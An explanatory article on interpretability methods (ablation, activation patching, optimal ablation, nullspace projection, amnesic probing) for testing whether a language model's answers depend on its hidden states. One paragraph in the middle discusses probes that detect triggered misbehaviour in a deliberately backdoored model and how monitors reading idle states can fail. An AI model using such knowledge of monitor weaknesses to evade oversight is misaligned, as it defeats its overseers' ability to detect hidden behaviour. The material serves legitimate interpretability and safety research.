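# Testing whether a model's answer depends on its intermediate representations: ablation, patching, skipping and bottlenecks

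## What it means for a hidden state to be needed

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer calculates a new list of numbers from the previous one, and the last list determines the output. The lists in between are the network's hidden states, or intermediate representations. Researchers often find recognisable content in them, such as a partial sum, the country in which a city lies, or a sign that a request is harmful. Finding such content does not show that the answer depends on it, because a network can compute a quantity without using it.

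Researchers test for that dependence in several ways. Ablation replaces a hidden state, or part of one, with a value that should carry no information about the input. Patching replaces it with the value it had when the model ran on a different input. Skipping runs the model without a layer or a reasoning step. A bottleneck is built into the network's design so that information from the input can reach the answer only through one chosen state, or only in a limited amount.

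### Layers, probes and interventions

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token. Every layer updates all the vectors, so a hidden state is the vector at a particular layer and token position.

The update is an addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write it as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

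h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between token positions, and h′_ℓ is the state after attention's output is added. MLP is a small network that transforms the content at each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds to it remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it, but they need not use it. The sum also gives information several routes around any single state, called bypasses.

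To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some variable from the state. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are learned from labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe does well on new examples, the variable can be read from the state. But the probe isn't part of the network, so its success doesn't show whether any later layer extracts the same information.

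The intervention do(h = h′) means running the model as usual, but setting the state h to the value h′ and letting everything after it recompute. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a "hard" intervention as replacing the mechanism that normally computes a variable with a constant. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it distinguishes observing a value from setting it. Among ordinary runs in which the state happens to equal h′, p(y | h = h′) is the share that end in answer y. This can differ completely from p(y | do(h = h′)), the share that end in y after an experimenter has forced the state to h′.

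### One sum, three models

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the natural way to work out (3 + 4) × 2 is to get 7 first, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Suppose three models all answer 14, and a probe reads a 7 from a hidden state in each of them.

Model A can get the answer only by computing the bracket's value, 7, which a later layer doubles. Model B works the same way, but it also memorised in training that this string of symbols goes with 14, and it uses that memorised answer whenever the doubling layer receives no number. Model C also has the 7 in its residual stream, but nothing uses it. C instead multiplies out the bracket and adds 6 and 8.

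For each model, we can ask whether a probe can read the variable from the state, whether changing the state changes the answer, and whether the model can still answer without the state. The second test changes the state by swapping the 7 for a 9. The third removes the state by replacing it with a value that represents no number.

| Model | Can a probe read the 7? | Answer with 9 in place of 7 | Answer with the 7 removed |
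|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 18 | fails |
| B | yes | 18 | 14 |
| C | yes | 14 | 14 |

Telling the three models apart takes both interventions. A tester who only removed the 7 would group B with C and conclude that B does not use the 7, although B doubles it on every ordinary run. A tester who only swapped in the 9 would group B with A and conclude that B cannot work without the 7.

Observing ordinary runs would not tell the models apart. On sums of the form (a + b) × 2, the input fixes both the state and the answer, so every run with a 9 in the state ends in 18, and p(18 | h = 9) is 1 in all three models. The models differ when the state is set to 9 on the prompt (3 + 4) × 2, where p(18 | do(h = 9)) is 1 in A and B and 0 in C.

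A state is *necessary* if the model no longer gives the answer, or loses accuracy, once the state or its content is unavailable. It is *sufficient* if supplying the state is enough to restore or produce the answer when the rest of the run is corrupted or removed. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores, averaged over a set of inputs:

necessity = 1 − (performance with the state ablated ÷ normal performance)

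sufficiency = performance with everything else ablated ÷ normal performance

If performance means the share of correct answers, the 7 has a necessity score of 1 in A on this sum, and 0 in B and C. To test sufficiency, the tester blanks out the numbers in the bracket and supplies the 7 by hand. A and B then answer 14 and C does not, so in B the 7 is sufficient but not necessary. Taken literally, the second formula ablates everything except the 7, including the "× 2", and then even A could not answer, so sufficiency depends on what else the tester leaves intact.

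### Readable, used and idle states in real models

Real models do hold intermediate results like the seven. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) tested LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small open model, on 4,401 arithmetic prompts. In 2,799 of them (about 64%), the intermediate result was the top candidate somewhere between layers 16 and 27. The paper found this by passing hidden states through the model's own output layer rather than by training a probe. With either method, the finding shows only that the result can be read from the hidden states, and A, B and C would all have produced it.

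Changing the state gives stronger evidence. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gave a model that accepts images a picture of the Canadian flag and a question about the capital. Changing the country-related part of the model's internal state, while keeping the picture and question the same, changed the answer from Ottawa to Athens. This rules out C's pattern for this case but does not distinguish between A and B.

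Models also have a counterpart to B's memorised route. They sometimes answer a chained question, such as naming the capital of the country where a given city lies, correctly while failing some of the single steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes such shortcuts to direct recall of the answer, and finds that this recall matters more in weaker models and on harder questions.

The closest match to model C is in *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026), which trained small transformers to give the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down, and takes the remainder on division by B. The models got 99.83% of unseen cases right, and linear probes read the rounded quotient very well (R² of 0.96) from the states at the token that gives D. The study then replaced what the output positions read from that token with the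 corresponding values from another run. If the quotient travelled along this route, values from a run with a different N should have changed the answer. They never did, and neither did values from a run with a different B. Values from a run with a different D changed the answer to that run's answer in 99.84% of cases, so D was the only information on this route that affected the answer. The quotient was substantially readable even from untrained networks with random weights, so its readability may be partly a by-product of mixing the inputs together.

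A model can also use content at one token but not use the same content at another. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that name a city and ask for the capital of its country, which the model answers without writing the country's name. Replacing the country content at an earlier token redirected the answer 79 percentage points more often than the same replacement in a random part of the state. At the last token, a probe read the country with 92 to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but even replacing the whole state there had no effect on the answer.

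A hidden state can hold the right answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B to report a value that the prompt had assigned hundreds of tokens earlier. When the model picked the wrong value, a probe on the final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, already used separate tests for whether an image model "has" a concept and whether the concept causes its predictions. Their models did well on the tests of having and reusing concepts but failed the tests of causality.

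Whether a hidden state is needed matters because people increasingly rely on hidden states to explain and monitor models. "It added first and then doubled" is a true explanation of A but a false one of C, even though the probe evidence is the same for both. An engineer who tries to correct C by editing the 7 will not change its answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a failure of this kind in Google's Gemma. A direction in the hidden state showed whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, and it could be read on new prompts, but pushing the state along that direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk.

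The case is less clear for monitoring. Barez and colleagues cite a probe that detected triggered misbehaviour in a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC (a measure of how well a score separates two classes) above 99%, and they argue that detection needs only the presence of information. That is correct, but a monitor on an idle state works only as long as the state and the behaviour happen to occur together. There is some evidence that probes rely on such states. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared features that mattered to both a probe and the model's output with features that mattered only to the probe. Ablating the shared features flipped the output substantially more often than ablating the same number of probe-only features.

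### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to claims about the inside of models. Association concerns which things occur together. Intervention concerns what happens, on average, when someone changes something. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a single case if something had been different, given what actually happened. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one.

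The paper's running example is refusal. If a layer's state predicts whether the model will refuse a request, this supports the claim that refusal can be read from that layer. If setting the state to a chosen value changes how often the model refuses, this supports a claim about this intervention on these prompts, but it does not show that the tester has found *the* refusal mechanism. The counterfactual question is what change to the state would have made the model refuse a particular harmful request that it carried out.

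In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be interpreted more strongly than the evidence supported. This figure depends on how they graded verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it reflects ambiguous wording more than error.

They argue that patching shows that manipulating a component is sufficient to change the behaviour, but that saying this answer would have been different without the component is a counterfactual claim, which needs a model of what stays fixed. A doctor cannot both treat and not treat the same person, but a tester can run the same prompt twice, once with the state changed, and Geiger and colleagues stress that researchers can measure and manipulate networks with perfect precision. This removes much of the difficulty, but the tester must still choose what to hold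 fixed, and in model B that choice changes the result. If the 7 is removed and the rest of B runs freely, the answer is 14. If the 7 is removed and the memorised route is held at the inactive value it had in the ordinary run, B fails. Both results are exact, but the first shows whether B needs the 7 when the memorised route can respond to its removal, and the second shows whether B needs it when that route stays inactive.

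### What a claim of necessity has to specify

"The 7 is necessary" is therefore incomplete without at least a description of what the tester removed, whether the whole vector or only the part that encodes one variable (as in amnesic probing), and from where. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. The nesting depth was readable from the residual stream, but removing it did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Interventions on the quantities that determine where the model attends indicated that depth and distance information helped form that link, so the first result shows only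 that depth was unnecessary under one way of removing it.

A claim that a hidden state is needed also needs to state what replaced it, since no replacement is perfectly empty. Karim and colleagues faced this problem when they overwrote the crucial value in the prompt with the word "REDACTED". They concede that the word is not neutral, and propose trying several replacements and trusting only the results that hold for all of them.

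Later parts of the network might also react to the loss of a hidden state. B's memorised route is a simple case of self-repair, in which later components change their output in a way that compensates for the loss.

Whether a hidden state counts as needed also depends on the metric. Suppose that removing the 7 leaves B's answer at 14 but lowers the probability B gives it from 0.99 to 0.60. The number of correct answers doesn't change, but a measure based on probabilities shows a large effect. Finally, the result depends on the set of inputs, because B can fall back on memory only for sums it has memorised.

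People tend to use "necessary" for three different claims, which that last point separates. Suppose we test B on the hundred problems (a + b) × 2, where a and b are single digits, and B has memorised the answers to sixty. For individual answers, B needs the intermediate sum on forty prompts but not on the sixty it has memorised. For accuracy on the task, removing the sum takes B from 100% to 60%, a necessity score of 0.4. The third claim, that *any* model trained on the task must have the intermediate sum, is false, because C gets all hundred right without it.

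An experiment on a single trained network cannot show that every model needs a given hidden state to do the task. Repeating the training from different random starting points helps a little. After studying brackets, Sharma and colleagues trained four models to match verbs with their subjects. Blocking the one link from subject to verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of them, but not in the fourth, which had learned the task just as well. The same limit applies to experiments on latent reasoning tokens, the hidden vectors that some models feed back into themselves in place of written steps. A finished model may fail without these tokens even though another model, trained without them from the start, would have reached the same accuracy.

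## Choosing what replaces the removed state

To ablate a hidden state, the tester has to replace it with another vector, because the next layer needs a vector as its input. The replacement can itself damage the answer, so the same state can look indispensable or useless depending on which replacement the tester chooses.

Write h(x) for the value of the state on input x, and M(x, a) for the model's output on x when the tester sets the state to a. An ordinary run is M(x, h(x)), or M(x) for short. Researchers mostly choose among six replacements:

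| Ablation | What replaces h(x) | Does it depend on x? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | no |
| Mean | E[h(X′)], the average over a reference set of inputs | no |
| Resample | h(X′), where X′ is a randomly drawn input | no |
| Gaussian noise | h(x) + ε, where ε is random and normally distributed | yes |
| Counterfactual | h(π(x)), where π(x) is an edited version of x | yes |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the lowest expected loss | no |

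### What each replacement is for

Setting a component's output to zero tests whether the model could do without that component. Attention modules and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that setting one of those outputs to zero therefore has the same effect as deleting the module. Setting the output to its mean has the same effect as replacing the module with a constant. The paper uses both methods to cut GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, down to the parts that a single task requires. The equivalence between zeroing and deletion holds only for module outputs. Zeroing the whole residual stream at some layer erases everything that the earlier layers have added up, and leaves a vector that ordinary runs do not produce.

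In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider replacing a value with its mean slightly more principled than replacing it with zero, because zero has no special meaning in most models. Models trained with dropout are an exception, because dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training and later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. But Li and Janson (2024) note in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that dropout also rewards redundancy. The model spreads its work over more components, so each one looks less important.

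Mean ablation removes a state's variation and keeps its typical level. Resampling inserts a value that the state takes on some input, but that value comes from a different run than the surrounding states. Gaussian noise became known through causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts. Causal tracing adds noise to the input vectors of the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". The amount of noise matters a great deal. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the model can recover the right completion with slightly less noise than the original method used.

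Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement from a prompt that differs from x in one chosen respect. In the much-studied indirect object identification task, each sentence names two people, say Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person Mary gives something to. GPT-2 small completes it with "John". The counterfactual prompt changes only the names, which makes the test precise. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, swapping states between a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and one about the country Joe Biden leads finds the components that process the person's identity, but not those that represent that the answer is a country. The same pairs of prompts can also test whether a state is sufficient. However, someone has to devise the edits for each task, and suitable pairs may not exist for general behaviours.

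### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and *partial* if it isn't. The distinction matters most when the model stays accurate, because after a partial ablation it may still be relying on information the replacement carried over from the original state.

Adding noise is a partial ablation because h(x) is still in the sum. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, on factual prompts. It gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%, which fell to 12.3% with noise on the subject and to 8.7% with fixed vectors in place of the subject. The noise had therefore probably left some information about the subject intact. Counterfactual ablation is partial by design. The edited prompt keeps most of the original wording, so the replacement can still indicate, for instance, that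 a name comes next.

Even a mean can leak information about the removed state if it is taken over too few prompts. Li and Janson averaged each component's values separately at each token position, except that they pooled the late positions. Only the longest prompt in their data reached the last position, so a separate mean there would have been that prompt's own state.

### Deletion and spoofing

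Replacing a state can lower performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about x that later layers would have used. Spoofing is the damage done by false information in the replacement. This false information may make the model treat x as a different input, or it may conflict with the rest of the run and produce later states unlike any in training. A test of necessity should measure only deletion.

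Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one state to tell them apart. If the information in that state is missing, the model should give each of the two labels a probability of 0.5. If the tester instead inserts the state from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1. Li and Janson measure loss by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The even split has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and the confident error has an infinite loss, even though the model has lost the same information in both cases.

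Model B from the previous section, which doubles the 7 but has also memorised the 14, is a more extreme case. B answers 18 if resampling replaces the 7 with a 9, but it still answers 14 if the replacement represents no number. All the damage from resampling is therefore spoofing, and a tester who only resampled would wrongly conclude that B needs the 7 on this prompt.

### Two small cases

Replacing a state with zeros or means can mislead just as badly. Suppose a unit (one number in a hidden state) is 4 on half of all inputs and 6 on the other half. The next step fires only when the unit is above 2, as it always is on ordinary runs, and the model answers correctly only if that step fires. Zero ablation sets the unit to 0, so the step never fires and every answer is wrong. Mean ablation sets it to 5, and every answer stays right. Resampling sets it to 4 or 6, and every answer stays right too.

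Now suppose the unit's value is −1 on half of all inputs and +1 on the other half, and the next step fires when the absolute value exceeds 0.5. Again, the step fires on every ordinary run. The mean is 0, so mean ablation and zero ablation are the same intervention here, and both break every answer. Resampling breaks none, because it supplies −1 or +1 and the step still fires.

In both cases, the difference between the unit's two values doesn't affect the answer. The model still works if a constant replaces the unit's value, as long as the constant is above 2 in the 4-or-6 case, or more than 0.5 from zero in the other. An engineer who plans to delete the unit needs to know that zeros break the model. But a researcher who asks whether the answer depends on information in the unit should conclude that it doesn't.

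Damage of this kind also occurs in real networks. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied MambaVision, an image classifier that combines attention with another type of layer. They replaced the output of each block with its mean. For comparison, they made a change of exactly the same size but shuffled its components, so that it bore no relation to what the block had computed. On 50,000 images, the shuffled change did practically the same damage in the smallest version of the model. Averaged over blocks, the difference in accuracy was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points (a 90% interval). In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, mean ablation was worse than the shuffled change by up to 4.2 points, so the test can detect lost content. Mean ablation did little damage in MambaVision, about 0.34 points per block, and most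 of it seems to have come from disturbing the network at that place rather than from losing what the block had computed.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least harm. Optimal ablation sets the state to

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where X is a random input from the task and L measures how far the ablated output is from the model's ordinary output. The expected loss under an ablation is its loss gap, Δ. Because the comparison is with the model's own output and not with the correct answer, a change that happens to correct an error still counts as damage.

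No total ablation can have a smaller gap than the optimal one. Let R be the replacement in some other total ablation, which may be random, and let g(a) = E[L(M(X, a), M(X))] be the expected loss when the replacement is always a. Since R is independent of X, the expected loss given R = a is g(a), and averaging over R gives Δ = E[g(R)]. By the definition of a*, g(a) ≥ g(a*) for every a, so Δ ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt. The proof does not cover partial ablations, where R depends on X.

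Model A, which can answer only by doubling the sum, illustrates the result. The test set is the hundred problems from (0 + 0) × 2 to (9 + 9) × 2, and the loss is the number of wrong answers. If the tester fixes the state at 9, the most common sum, A still gets ten problems right. If the tester resamples the sum from a random problem, A gets 6.7 right on average, because resampling averages over constants, most of which do worse than 9. Even with the best constant, A gets ninety problems wrong, so an unlucky choice of replacement can't explain the loss.

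There is no general formula for the best constant, a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, with a separate constant for each token position. If gradient descent stops before reaching the best constant, the measured gap is too large, so apart from sampling error, the method tends to overstate a component's importance. The mean is optimal when the rest of the network is linear in the state and the loss is squared distance. In the −1-or-+1 case, the next step is sharply nonlinear, and the mean is the worst possible choice.

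Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification:

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
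| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal gap was about a ninth of the gap under zeros and a third of the gap under means. The optimal constant contains no more information about the input than the other total replacements do, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the components matches the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier measures where a good counterfactual exists. Optimal ablation matches it most closely and needs no edited prompts. The optimal and counterfactual gaps are nearly equal for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

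A small optimal gap can be misleading because the fitted constant may activate a mechanism that is idle in ordinary runs. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely in complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. But Heimersheim and Nanda describe "backup" attention heads in this task, which take over when a tester ablates the heads that normally supply the name. The constant can also contain information about the task as a whole. If every prompt in the test set had the same answer, a constant could supply it, and the gap would be zero even for the component that normally works out the answer.

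### What later work found

Li and Janson also applied optimal ablation to circuits, subsets of a model's components and connections that perform a task with everything else ablated. With 1,000 connections left intact, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

A later comparison was less favourable to optimal ablation. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) searched for circuits using different replacements and measured how far each circuit's behaviour was from the full model's. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the distance was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual ablation, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. But the benchmark also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits, which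 gave that method an advantage. In a model that the team had trained to contain a known circuit, means and optimal constants identified the true connections slightly better than counterfactuals did (AUROC of 0.78 and 0.77, against 0.73). The comparison also did not fully test optimal ablation, because the original procedure needed too much compute and the team fitted the constants with a less demanding one.

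The choice of replacement seems to matter more when the tester ablates more of the model at once. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) evaluated its circuits with counterfactual values. With mean values instead, the accuracy of some circuits fell to zero, while another kept an accuracy of 0.92. This pattern was consistent with circuits becoming more sensitive to the replacement as more connections are ablated. The choice also affected a result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), where circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they were extracted from than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values, but in none with means, and it was absent with zeros. The study concluded that the advantage came from the resampled values rather than from real specialisation.

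Other conclusions do not depend on the choice of replacement. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five models, replacing activations first with zeros and then with means, and reached the same conclusions both times. One likely reason is that they compared each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and type, so damage common to both cancelled out.

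### Replacements that create unnatural states

Researchers often object that ablation pushes a model out of distribution, into states that ordinary inputs never produce. Li and Janson reply that this can't be the right criterion for judging a replacement, because the values inside a network are so closely related that changing nearly any one of them produces a combination the network has never had. A harmful replacement may also be a value that ordinary inputs do produce, like the 9 that makes B answer 18.

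Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examine when unnatural states do harm. They first prove that such states are hard to avoid. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the centre and so outside the disc. Similar swaps can produce states outside any region of natural states unless that region is a box aligned with the axes. The team also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search, which learns which part of a state represents a variable and then swaps that part between runs.

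Some of this divergence does not undermine claims about behaviour. A change has no effect if it lies in the null space of the next layer's weights, meaning the directions those weights map to zero. It also has no effect if the new value stays on the same side of every boundary that matters later. In the 4-or-6 case, for example, the unit never naturally takes the value 5, but 5 is still above 2, as 4 and 6 are.

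The harmful kind activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues construct a small example in which a state of four numbers feeds three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "class A" if the outputs of the three units sum to more than zero. The natural states of class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which give sums of 0.25 and 0.5. The natural states of class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which both give 0. Unit u₃ outputs 0 for all four states.

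To turn B into A, a tester adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and scores 0.5, so the network now answers A. The intervention seems to have worked, but the whole score comes from u₃, which plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A. Joshi and colleagues list the absence of such effects as one of the assumptions behind patching and want studies to disclose those assumptions.

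Replacing the state with a mean works no better in this example. The average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores exactly 0, so the network does not assign it to class A.

Testing only a few contexts can also miss a hidden pathway. In an extension of the example, the altered state still leads to class A in many contexts, but it leads to a third class when a certain context value exceeds 0.75. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 would have that effect. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in varied contexts and reporting how far it moves states from their natural distribution.

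Their proposed remedy is the counterfactual latent loss. It applies to methods that learn how to intervene, such as distributed alignment search, and adds a penalty to their training. For each altered state ĥ, the tester averages natural states that have the intended values of the variables, and calls the average c. The penalty is

½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½cos(ĥ, c)

which is lowest when the altered state matches the average. In a language model based on Llama, small amounts of this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version that acted only on the relevant dimensions reduced the distance between natural and altered states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned interventions also transferred better to classes outside the training set.

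The penalty is only a partial remedy. Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell harmful divergence from harmless, so the penalty reduces both. They tested the modified version only in simple settings. The penalty's target is an average of natural states, and in their small network such an average can fall outside the class it is meant to represent.

### A rule for choosing

The choice of replacement should depend on the question. Zeros are right for deciding whether to delete a module, and counterfactual values are right for finding which states respond to a particular feature of the prompt. To find out whether the answer needs *any* information that a state contains about the input, the tester should use more than one kind of total ablation. Mean ablation and resampling take little compute and fail in different situations. Optimal ablation is worth the extra compute when both of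 them damage the model's answers and much depends on the result.

If the results disagree, the tester should go by the total ablation that does the least damage. Karim and colleagues' advice to trust only results that hold under several replacements is sound for a claim that the model needs a state. But if even one uninformative replacement preserves accuracy, the model can answer without the information in the state. Several replacements that destroy accuracy do not outweigh this result, because each may have done its damage by spoofing. In the −1-or-+1 case, zeros and means both break every answer, but resampling preserves accuracy, so the model does not need the state's information. Likewise, a visual model that fails when zeros replace its latent reasoning tokens, but not when it skips them, can answer without them. The proof above also supports this rule, because every total ablation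 has a gap at least as large as the optimal one, which makes the smallest gap found the closest estimate of the optimal gap.

Such a success counts only if the replacement is independent of the input, which excludes noise and counterfactual values, and if the correct answers vary enough that a constant can't supply them. It also shows only that the model doesn't need the state; the model may still use it, as with the 7 in B.

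A drop in accuracy is convincing evidence that the model depends on a state when even a well-fitted constant can't prevent the drop. Some doubt remains, because every possible value of the state may suggest some particular input to the rest of the model. In that case no constant is neutral, and part of the gap measured with the optimal constant is due to spoofing.

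## Removing one variable from a hidden state

Total ablation replaces everything a hidden state contains, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which part mattered. Researchers therefore also try to remove a single variable and leave the rest of the state unchanged.

The simplest method starts from a linear probe for the variable. Let w be the probe's weight vector, rescaled to length 1. The tester subtracts the part of the state that lies along w:

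h′ = h − (h·w)w

Now h′·w is 0 on every input, so the probe always makes the same prediction. The tester runs the rest of the model from h′ and measures the change in accuracy. Researchers often take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the variable, and little or no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the subtraction removed the variable from the state, which it usually doesn't do.

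### Checking the probe

The direction w matters only if the probe reads the variable from the state and has not memorised the labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a part-of-speech probe can learn to pair "walk" with "verb" as an entry in a lookup table. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word in the vocabulary the same random label wherever it occurs. The tester trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and a low value suggests memorisation.

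A low value may also arise because the control task can be learned from the hidden state. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, although other tests had indicated that it was highly selective. The control task's random labels depend on the word's identity, and hidden states contain that information.

The control should match the shortcut the tester suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well from position alone. So the study shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in its main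 analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Another shortcut is elimination. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, found that a probe for an option the model had not chosen could detect the chosen option and select the other.

### Two copies of one variable

Removing the direction found by a sound probe can leave all the information about a variable in the hidden state. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a state that contains a variable y twice, h = (y, y), where y is 1 or −1. Suppose the fitted probe uses only the first number, so its direction is w = (1, 0). Projecting out w gives h′ = (0, y). The original probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on h′ recovers y perfectly from the second number.

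The effect on the model's accuracy depends on which copy of y the later layers use. Accuracy falls to chance if they use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. The state still contains y in both cases, so the experiment doesn't test what the model does without it.

If the model still answers correctly after the tester removes the first number, that is therefore no evidence that it can do without y. A failure shows that the model uses the first number, but not that it needs y. For example, a model might give a memorised answer only when both numbers are zero. It would fail when the tester removes one copy of y and succeed when the tester removes both.

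Removing the direction of a probe that weighted the two numbers equally would have erased both copies, because w = (1, 1)/√2 gives h′ = (0, 0). But training a probe finds a direction that predicts y well, and removing that direction may not erase y.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeat the projection until no linear classifier works. Their method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

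1. Train a linear classifier with weight matrix W₀ to predict the variable.
2. Project every state onto the nullspace of W₀, which is the set of vectors x with W₀x = 0. For a variable with two values, W₀ can be a single row, and this step is the formula above.
3. Train a new classifier W₁ on the projected states and project again.
4. Stop when no new classifier does better than always guessing the most common value.

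The combined projection keeps only the part of each state that lies in all of the nullspaces. If no linear classifier can predict the variable better than always guessing the majority class, the variable is *linearly guarded*. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a variable guarded across a whole dataset may not be guarded within a subset. For example, gender may be guarded across all biographies, but a linear classifier may still be able to predict it among those of nurses.

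"Null It Out: Guarding Protected Attributes by Iterative Nullspace Projection" tested INLP on gender in word vectors. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds lowered it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-chosen directions, such as the difference between "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7%. After 35 rounds, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender 85.0% of the time.

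### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned INLP into a test of whether a model uses a variable. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, and measured how well it still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the version below, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was 94%.

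| Property removed | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy before removal (majority guess) | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% (13.2%) | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 92.6% | 83.1% |
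| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 93.9% | 94.3% |

The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing, because removing random directions did little damage. Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the hidden state, but removing them did not hurt BERT's predictions, so BERT did not need them at this layer. The evidence for grammatical relations is weak, because INLP had removed nearly the whole state and removing random directions was almost as destructive.

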